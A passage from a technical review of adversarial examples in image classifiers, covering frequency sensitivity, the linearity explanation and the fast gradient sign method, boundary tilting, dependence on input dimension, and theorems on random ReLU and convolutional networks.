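| Best earlier universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The wave fooled the networks on about 40 per cent of images at a perturbation size of 10/255 and nearly 70 per cent at 20/255. The perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the networks more often at 10/255, but building them requires training images and access to a model. VGG16 was easier to fool than DenseNet at both sizes, which is the reverse of the trend that Zhang and colleagues derive from their bounds.

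On the small-image datasets, hundreds of mutually perpendicular waves were effective. A ten-class network has at most ten non-zero singular values at any image, but more than ten perpendicular waves can affect its output because each can be partly aligned with the sensitive directions. To first order, the average effect of 300 perpendicular waves on one image (as a root mean square) is less than a fifth of the effect of that image's most sensitive direction. A universal wave therefore usually has to be larger than a perturbation made for a particular image.

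Effective waves also tend to have similar frequencies. A 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights per pair of channels, so it cannot independently set the gain at each of 1,024 frequencies. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained single layers to respond as strongly as possible to one frequency, the layers also responded strongly to nearby frequencies. This makes the attack easier, because an attacker who finds one fairly effective frequency can search near it for a better one.

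### Which frequencies matter

Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks were relatively robust to high frequencies and sensitive to low and middle ones, although adversarial perturbations are often assumed to be high-frequency noise, too fine for people to notice. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed a similar pattern. So did perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On the small-image datasets, these perturbations were concentrated at the frequencies each network was most sensitive to.

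Later results seem to disagree. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added waves to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures and found ordinary networks highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. (Their heat maps have low frequencies at the centre, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato's have high frequencies there.) Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, instead computed a damaging perturbation for each image, restricted to one frequency at a time. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, split the gradient of the loss into waves and measured how much of its squared length fell in each frequency band.

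| Training images | Yin and colleagues | Maiya and colleagues | Krishnamachari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all but the lowest | high | high |
| ImageNet | all but the lowest | low to middle | wide range, peak in the middle |
| TinyImageNet | not tested | low to middle | not tested |
| SVHN | not tested | not tested | low |

Differences in wave size may explain part of the disagreement over ImageNet. Yin and colleagues define their waves to have an ℓ2 size of 15.7 in each colour channel. A wave of 20/255 has a size of about 12, and one of 10/255 has a size of about 6. A frequency that is harmless at these smaller sizes may well be harmful at 15.7.

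Published claims about universal perturbations still conflict. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites one study in which high frequencies dominated the successful perturbations, and another in which convolutional networks tended to have smaller margins at low frequencies, so a smaller change there was enough to alter the answer. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the findings contradictory and notes that attacks using both low and high frequencies can work better than attacks using either alone.

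### How training shifts the sensitivity

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to fool it, usually shifts the network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found this across datasets and architectures. Maiya and colleagues found that sensitivity switched from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated their sensitivity further in that range.

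This shift makes the network more vulnerable to low-frequency noise. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. Training on images with random noise had a similar effect.

However, frequency alone does not fully predict robustness. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

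### Architecture or data?

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples simply depend on the dataset. They found the same differences between datasets whether they used ResNet-18 or VGG-16, and the differences remained after they shrank the larger images. This is good evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect of architecture, because both networks are convolutional and use small filters.

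In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) kept the data fixed and varied the architecture. They added a faint high-frequency pattern, different for each class, to every CIFAR-10 image and trained linear networks with three hidden layers. A convolutional network with small filters used the pattern to reach 98 per cent accuracy. Fully connected networks and networks with filters as wide as the image reached only 41 per cent, about what a linear network achieves on CIFAR-10 without the pattern. A network with small filters but separate weights at each position reached 55 per cent, so much of the effect of small filters depends on sharing weights across positions.

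Their explanation is that a filter covering only a few pixels must respond to a broad range of frequencies. This does not explain why small filters would favour high frequencies. The averaging filter (½, ½), for example, is small but responds most strongly to low ones. The training data probably determine which frequencies the filters favour. On MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures.

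Training can also override the preference. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies while training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9 to 87.1 per cent, but raised its accuracy on images containing only their lowest frequencies from 18.6 to 78.3 per cent.

Most plausibly, convolution makes waves the natural directions to examine and high frequencies easy to use, while the data and training method largely determine which frequencies a network relies on. The evidence on transformers is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that perturbations against vision transformers had more low-frequency content than those against a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. On ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

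Networks without convolution were also vulnerable. When Ortega Caro and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image, the attack succeeded at least 99.7 per cent of the time against every architecture, including the transformers and the fully connected networks.

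## The argument that linearity causes adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples a year earlier, they suspected that the networks were too nonlinear. They compared the misclassified images to the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. The linearity explanation remains a standard reference, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it to introduce the subject.

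The 2014 paper makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. The strong claim is that linearity is the main cause of the adversarial examples that trained networks have. The strong claim needs its own evidence, because it could be false even if the weak one is true.

### How tiny changes add up

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier's output should not depend on changes that small.

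Take a classifier that computes one score, w·x + b, and picks a class by its sign. A perturbation v changes the score by w·v. If no entry of v may exceed ε, the change is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as its weight:

```
v = ε · sign(w)
w·v = ε · (|w_1| + ... + |w_n|) = ε · ‖w‖₁
```

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or -0.01, and we change every number by 1/255:

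```
signs matched to the weights:   150,528 × 0.01 / 255   =  5.90
random signs, typically:       √150,528 × 0.01 / 255   =  0.015
ratio:                         √150,528                =  388
```

With random signs most of the contributions cancel, and a sum of n such terms is typically only √n times as large as one term. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. The matched one can take a two-class prediction from 99.7 per cent certainty to even odds, while the random one has almost no effect. (If the weights follow a normal distribution instead of all having the same size, the ratio falls from 388 to about 310.)

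The perturbation changes the answer only if it outweighs the clean score. The smallest ε that can do this is

```
ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁
```

A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable at x if its clean score is small compared with the sum of its absolute weights.

### The fast gradient sign method

The next premise is that deep networks are close to linear. A ReLU is piecewise linear, and so is a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several affine functions. Goodfellow and colleagues say that designers chose such units because gradient-based training works well on them. Even sigmoid networks need careful tuning to keep most units in the middle of the sigmoid curve, where it is nearly straight. If networks are close to linear, a perturbation computed for a linear model should fool them too.

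Let loss(x) be the training loss for an image x with its correct label, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. Near x,

```
loss(x + v) ≈ loss(x) + g_1·v_1 + ... + g_n·v_n
```

If each |v_j| is at most ε, we can maximise each term separately. The most that term j can contribute is ε·|g_j|, which it does when v_j = ε·sign(g_j). This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

```
v = ε · sign(g)
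predicted rise in loss = ε · ‖g‖₁
```

Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in each training step. If the limit is on the ℓ2 size instead, the best step points along g itself and the predicted rise is ε times the ℓ2 length of g.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation, because the loss rises whenever the correct class's score falls. For a ReLU network, the linear prediction for each logit is exact only within the input's linear region. In the toy network at (5, 1), for example, the gradient is (2, 2), so the step that lowers the output most reduces both inputs by ε. The output falls by exactly 4ε until ε reaches 1, where g1 switches off. At ε = 2, the linear prediction is -2, but the actual output is 0.

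### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to several small networks. The softmax classifier in the table has a single layer, so its logits are exactly linear in the input. The last row shows results for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response decreases with distance from a stored point.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
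| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST perturbations are easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. The paper argues that this size is acceptable because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 pixels had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, is closer to the usual idea of an adversarial example, because a change of 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, altered the predicted class.

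Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. But an error rate shows only that the step crossed a class boundary, not whether the loss rose by the predicted ε·‖g‖₁, half that or ten times that.

The same problem affects *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which measures how linear a network is by how much its accuracy drops under FGSM. Two exactly linear classifiers can have very different drops if one has larger weights relative to its clean scores. A large drop may therefore mean that a network is steep, and it isn't independent evidence that linearity causes vulnerability. A more direct test is to plot the logits along the FGSM direction. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for one image of a 4, and the logits were visibly piecewise linear. Later researchers have made such measurements on many more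 networks and images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports two other experiments that fit the linear explanation well. In the first, a maxout network was trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and FGSM still fooled it 86.2 per cent of the time. Random noise hardly changes a linear score, so training on it does little to correct the weights. The second experiment averaged the predictions of twelve separately trained maxout networks, and perturbations computed for the whole group fooled it 91.1 per cent of the time. The vulnerability therefore does not come from quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove.

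A perturbation made for one network often transfers to another, which may even assign the same wrong class. If all the networks resemble one linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested this, by making adversarial digits for a maxout network and giving them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When both the maxout network and the other network were wrong, the softmax classifier assigned the same class as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time.

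If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, agreement would be about 11 per cent. The RBF network also has a rate far above this, which the paper attributes to a linear component in its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that some digits look alike, so any classifier tends to confuse the same pairs. Only the gap between 84.6 and 54.3 per cent clearly favours the linear explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues themselves say that linearity does not account for every shared mistake.

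### Does the clean score grow too?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the first premise. Adding pixels raises ε·‖w‖₁, but it also raises the clean score w·x. If both grow in proportion to n, the smallest damaging ε stays the same.

They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM) that separates 3s from 7s. They trained one version on ordinary 28 by 28 MNIST images and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both misclassified 2.7 per cent of clean test images. Fooling the classifier on 99 per cent of images took a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

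They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM gives weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. To reach the class boundary, a perturbation has to change all 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, which turns that half grey. A person would also place such an image between the two classes.

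This refutes the weak claim taken literally, since the classifier is exactly linear, has 10,000 inputs and is still robust. However, Goodfellow and colleagues also say that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and Tanay and Griffin's next experiment supports that claim. They replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure noise and trained the SVM without regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), so it fitted every training image, including the noise. A barely visible, high-frequency perturbation could then fool the SVM, which was still linear and had the same number of inputs but different weights.

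### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin explain where such weights come from by starting with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one average to the other, so moving an image along it makes the image look more like the other class. Suppose that real images hardly vary in some other direction z. We can add a large multiple of z to the weight vector without changing how the classifier labels most real images. But the addition tilts the decision boundary so that it passes close to those images, and a small step along z can move an image across it.

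For example, suppose points are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.001 along another. Turning the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first axis, towards the second, changes the class of only 0.2 per cent of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

On the 3s and 7s, the strength of the regularisation controlled the tilt. The SVM's weight vector was about 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction with strong regularisation and 83 degrees from it with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. The weakly regularised classifiers overfitted, and their adversarial perturbations were smaller and looked like random noise.

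In an extreme case, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images before training a linear classifier, so that every direction had equal variance. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it. The classifier misclassified only 1.5 per cent of clean images, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 10^-18 could change its output.

Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a related account. If real images occupy a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface, and the training images do little to determine how a network behaves off the surface. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training against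 perturbations removes the tilt.

Boundary tilting is compatible with linearity, because a flat boundary can tilt. The linear account explains how many small changes add up, and boundary tilting explains why the network's weights might make it respond strongly to directions that mean nothing to a person.

### Growth with the square root of the dimension

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, return to the original premise and correct it. The 2014 calculation keeps the average weight the same as n grows. In practice, initial weights have a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, so the matched perturbation shifts the score by about

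```
ε · n · (1/√n) = ε · √n
```

With 150,528 inputs, a typical weight is 0.0026 instead of 0.01, and a change of 1/255 shifts the score by 1.5 instead of 5.9. As n grows, the clean score stays about the same size because its terms, which have independent random weights, partly cancel, as in the random-sign calculation. For an untrained network, the shift therefore grows relative to the clean score.

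The disagreement with Tanay and Griffin is about how the weights of neighbouring pixels are related. Enlarging an image makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal, and a regularised SVM gives them nearly equal weights. The clean score therefore grows with the number of pixels as fast as the change caused by the perturbation. With independent random weights, the clean score would grow more slowly than that change.

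To extend the result to deep networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write each derivative of a logit as a sum over active paths, as Alexandr and Montúfar do for the Jacobian. In the expected square of this derivative, the cross terms between different paths are zero because the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Each remaining term is the product of the weight variances along one path, multiplied by the probability that the path is active. The standard weight variance for ReLU networks is 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, and a ReLU is on about half the time, so the 2 and the ½ cancel in every hidden layer. Apart from a constant, this leaves the product of 1/(number of inputs) along the path, and these products sum to 1 over all paths that lead to a logit.

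The expected squared length of the gradient therefore does not depend on the depth, width or image size. If all n pixels contribute equally to it, each derivative has a size of order 1/√n, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is of order √n.

The proof assumes that the weights do not affect whether a ReLU is on, which is only approximately true. It covers convolutional layers, with or without strides, but not skip connections. It also describes networks before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size, all with the same number of parameters.

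After training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and larger networks were easier to fool, although their accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. With stronger perturbations in training, the norm grew less with n, and it stopped growing at about the perturbation strength where clean accuracy began to fall. This fits the point about neighbouring weights, because a sufficiently regularised network can respond to copied pixels as if they were a single pixel.

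Copied pixels add no detail, so images that really have a higher resolution are also worth testing. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, using four architectures with and without defences, and consistently found that higher resolution made adversarial examples easier to construct.

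Their results lie between the predictions of the two theories. They measured the perturbation needed to fool a ResNet-50, protected by a denoising step, on 90 per cent of photographs of vegetable seeds. Its root-mean-square size per pixel fell from about 2.1/255 at the lowest resolution to 1.1/255 at the highest, a factor of about 1.9. An EfficientNet protected by JPEG compression showed almost the same fall. Tanay and Griffin's argument implies no change, while growth with √n implies a fall by a factor of 6.25.

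Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the data instead of the network. Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are almost unavoidable for any classifier in a high-dimensional space if each class is spread widely enough through that space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes are far too concentrated for this result to be informative. They estimated that the volume a class occupies shrinks like e^(-λn), with λ at least 0.66 for every class listed. For perturbations of the usual size, Shafahi and colleagues' bound would be informative only if λ were below roughly 0.0003. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from the data or from the architecture.

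### Why several steps beat one

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise a different objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They argue that if a network were linear, the gradient would not change from step to step, so extra steps should not help an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual stronger attack, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the allowed distance if it has gone too far. It fools networks more often than FGSM, which takes a single step.

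This is correct for two classes, but with three or more the extra steps can help even if every logit is exactly linear. The loss gradient combines the gradients of all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, which change during the attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the logits of classes A and B are 3.5 and 4.5 below that of the correct class. A perturbation (v1, v2) raises A's logit by v1 - v2 and B's by 5·v1 + v2, relative to the correct class. Initially A is more probable than B, so the gradient has signs (+, -). With ε = 1, FGSM moves to (1, -1), where A's logit is still 1.5 too low and B's 0.5 too low, so the attack fails. With small steps, B becomes more probable than A halfway to (1, -1). The gradient for the second pixel then becomes positive, and the attack ends at (1, 1), where B's logit is 1.5 above that of the correct class.

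So PGD's advantage is not by itself a measure of nonlinearity. In ReLU networks, though, part of the advantage probably comes from crossing into regions with different gradients, and this part weakens the strong claim. It doesn't affect the weak claim, which requires only that some linear models be vulnerable.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have the best evidence that the linear approximation explains much of the damage even under iterative attacks. They trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with several training methods and attacked them with PGD. The share of images on which PGD fooled a network followed the average length of its loss gradient almost exactly, regardless of the training method. Networks trained with a simple penalty on the gradient resisted PGD about as well as equally accurate networks trained on PGD examples.

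However, these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of the range, or about 1.3/255. The perturbations in Salvatore and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison are as large as 8/255, about six times that size. A network that is nearly linear over the smaller distance may curve considerably over the larger one.

### Steepness and linearity

A large gradient also does not imply linearity. The function sin(1000·x) has a slope of 1,000 at zero, so increasing x from 0 to 0.001 raises it to 0.84. A linear function with the same slope would have reached 1, and the sine soon turns back down. A steep function can therefore be vulnerable whether or not it is linear. Linearity keeps the slope constant, which makes a damaging perturbation easy to predict from one gradient.

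The measurements of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore support the view that steepness causes vulnerability and that very small perturbations act almost linearly, but they do not show that a less linear network would be safer. The RBF network in the 2014 experiments is some evidence that it would be, since FGSM fooled it less often and it had very low confidence in its wrong answers. But it was also much less confident on clean images (60.6 per cent on average), and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep RBF networks, those that resisted perturbations fitted even the training data badly. Networks trained to resist perturbations are evidence to the contrary, because they become both harder to fool and more linear.

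The strong claim is therefore incomplete even for perturbations over which a network is nearly linear, because it does not explain why training produces steep slopes in directions in which people do not notice changes.

### Exponential misalignment and other explanations

Researchers have not agreed on that reason. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In a ResNet-18, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition.

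Salvatore and colleagues instead look at the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, this set contains every possible image for which the network gives the class a probability above 90 per cent. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the formula for effective rank with variances in place of singular values.

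For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. They argue that if the network's cat region extends in almost every direction, some part of it must lie close to any photograph of a dog.

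In a test of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, the more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those regions. The dimension was still about 250 in the most robust networks. These are correlations, since none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension.

The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies about equally in all directions. If the cat region is close to every noise image, the gradient steps barely move the samples, so the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A high measured dimension may therefore be partly a result of short distances rather than their cause.

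Salvatore and colleagues also calculate distances for an artificial class region shaped like an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. This shows the direction of the effect, but 50 is still much larger than the squared ℓ2 size of an adversarial perturbation, which is at most about 3 for a change of 8/255 per pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

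High dimension is also not enough to cause adversarial examples. In Tanay and Griffin's problem with black and white halves, the classifier classifies any image as white if its right half is bright enough on average. This leaves almost all of the 10,000 dimensions free, so the class region is enormous by Salvatore and colleagues' measure. But an image from the black class is at an ℓ2 distance of at least 35 from that region, because half the picture has to turn grey to reach it.

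## What has been proved for networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers that hold no information about any image. If such a network already has adversarial examples, overfitting and patterns in the data cannot be the cause, which leaves the layered structure and the scale of the weights.

A random network has no correct labels to compare its outputs with, so theorems about it use a simpler definition of an adversarial perturbation. The network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class, and a perturbation is adversarial if it flips the sign and is much shorter than x. The theorems hold for a fixed input and most draws of the weights. They therefore apply to most inputs from any source, whereas the result of Shafahi and colleagues depends on how the data are spread out.

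Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated the length of a random network's gradient. A gradient approximates the change in a network's output only for very small steps, but an adversarial example lies some distance from the original input. The theorems in this section apply to steps of that size.

### The smallest possible distance

Let x have d entries of size about 1, so that its length is √d. Take a linear classifier with the score w·x, where the entries of w are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. Then w has length close to 1, and the score is typically about 1 in size. The distance from x to the class boundary is

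```
|w·x| / |w|  ≈  1  =  |x| / √d
```

For an image of 150,528 numbers, this is 1/388 of the length of the input, or about 0.26 per cent.

A much shorter perturbation would rarely flip the sign of the score. The score is within 0.01 of zero in only 0.8 per cent of draws, so a perturbation of length 0.01 cannot flip the sign in nearly all other draws. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use this comparison in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* to argue that a distance of order |x|/√d is essentially the smallest possible.

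Strictly, the comparison covers only linear classifiers. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, the distance from x to the decision boundary is at least |f(x)|/K. This bound is also of order 1 or more as long as K stays bounded and f(x) is not unusually close to zero.

### Fully connected networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind. It covers ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With high probability, an adversarial example lies within |x|/√d of the input x, up to a logarithmic factor. An attacker can find it by gradient flow, a path that always follows the current gradient.

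The proof shows that the network is steep near x, but not that it is linear there. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can still produce outputs in every direction after the ReLUs switch off most of its columns. Close to x, only a few of the units that were clearly on can switch off. The gradient therefore stays longer than some constant, although its direction may change. Moving against it steadily lowers a positive output until the sign flips.

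Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, also proved near-linearity for networks with one hidden layer, which can be much wider than the input. For a smooth activation, the second derivative in any direction is at most of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Over a step of length R, the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√d, while its length is of order 1. This makes the network almost linear over any distance much shorter than the length of x, and a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output.

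ReLU networks need a different argument, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. A rough calculation shows why these jumps change the gradient only slightly. With 150,528 inputs, a step of length 1 perpendicular to x turns the input by 1/388 of a radian. If the step does not depend on the weights, the probability that a given hidden unit switches is this angle divided by π, or about 1 in 1,200. In a network with a million hidden units, about 800 switch, but the resulting changes have random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 4 per cent. The proof is harder because a gradient step does depend on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore had to bound the change in the gradient for every possible step at once, which is why their theorem limits the width.

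In direct tests on random networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples. The success rate also reached 100 per cent with up to six hidden layers, but deeper networks had to be larger.

Bubeck and colleagues say their theorems confirm the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. That is fair for random two-layer networks. They also note that, with ReLU, the step can follow a direction that does not depend on x, which gives a universal perturbation. But the step has to lower positive outputs and raise negative ones, so a single fixed vector can fool the network only on inputs from one of the two classes, and the other class needs the opposite vector.

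In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to ReLU networks of any constant depth. The widths can rise and fall from layer to layer, provided that the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, each containing only the units that switch in that layer, and show that every term is small throughout a ball around x. The constants in the theorem grow exponentially with depth.

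Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, the only direction a gradient attack uses. This is hard because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. In a two-layer network, however, Wx alone determines which units are on at x and how steep they are. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Wx, so it can be treated as freshly drawn.

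The gradient is the sum of a random normal vector perpendicular to x, with length of order 1, and a component along x that is smaller by a factor of about √d. For a random network, the adversarial perturbation therefore looks like noise and is almost unrelated to the image.

The scale of the input matters unless the activation is positively homogeneous, as ReLU is. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation max(0, z - 1). If x is much shorter than √d, every unit's input stays well below 1, so all the units are off and a small perturbation does not change the output.

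### Very deep random networks are nearly constant

Some restriction on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a sufficiently deep and wide random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input of length 1. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between the outputs for any two such inputs is at most of order √(log d / d). The outputs then all have the same sign, so there are no adversarial examples.

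This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. If the angle is θ before a very wide layer, the cosine of the angle afterwards is

```
( sin θ + (π - θ)·cos θ ) / π
```

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 5 after 100. A final random layer would give them opposite signs with a probability of about 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it acted on the original inputs.

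A ReLU network without biases is linear along every ray from the origin, so the output of a very deep one with random weights is close to a constant times the length of the input x.

The theorem requires a depth of at least d³, or about 480 million layers for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Bartlett and colleagues do not establish how sensitivity falls at depths between a constant and d³.

### Convolutional networks and the symmetry argument

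Daniely and Schacham conjectured that a similar theorem holds for convolutional networks, which are harder to analyse because the entries of a convolution's matrix are not independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives the first proof, which relies on symmetry and does not use the gradient.

If the input has c channels, each position holds a vector of c numbers. Random normal weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so applying the same rotation to all these vectors has the same effect as drawing new weights for the first layer. We can therefore study how a fixed network responds to a randomly rotated input instead of how a random network responds to a fixed input.

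Suppose also that every activation is odd, meaning that σ(-z) = -σ(z), as with tanh. Then f(-x) = -f(x), and if c is even, -x is one of the rotated copies of x. Positive and negative outputs are therefore equally common among the copies. The last step uses an isoperimetric inequality, which implies that in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, about 95 per cent of the surface lies within 0.02 of any equator. Nearly every rotated copy of x is therefore close both to copies with positive outputs and to copies with negative outputs.

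For odd activations, this works at any depth and width. The later layers can have arbitrary weights, as long as those weights do not depend on the first layer's. Daniely proves a version for ReLU networks of constant depth, which also requires showing that neither sign is too rare among the copies.

This result shows that adversarial examples exist however curved the later layers make the function, so near-linearity is not necessary for them. But the argument gives no way to find one. Montanari and Wu point out the same gap in isoperimetric arguments about data, which explain why adversarial examples are common but, unlike near-linearity, do not explain why a single gradient is enough to find them.

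Daniely's guarantee also gives a weaker bound on distance. For the least favourable inputs, the bound is of order |x|/√c, where c is the number of channels. With 1,024 positions and 64 channels, √c is 8, whereas √d is 256, where d is the total number of input entries (65,536). For smooth activations, Daniely and Mehalel close this gap by proving that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 0.95 if no input entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. When most entries are not close to zero, this length is of order |x|/√d.

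The table gives each distance as a fraction of the length of x, without constants:

| Result | Activation | Depth | Width | Distance | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, fully connected | ReLU | constant | each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, times a log factor | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, fully connected | smooth | two layers | less than exponential in d | 1/√d | one gradient step |
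| Bubeck and colleagues, fully connected | ReLU | two layers | above d·log²d, below about exp(d^0.24) | 1/√d | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues, fully connected | ReLU | constant | no exponential gap between layers | 1/√d | one gradient step |
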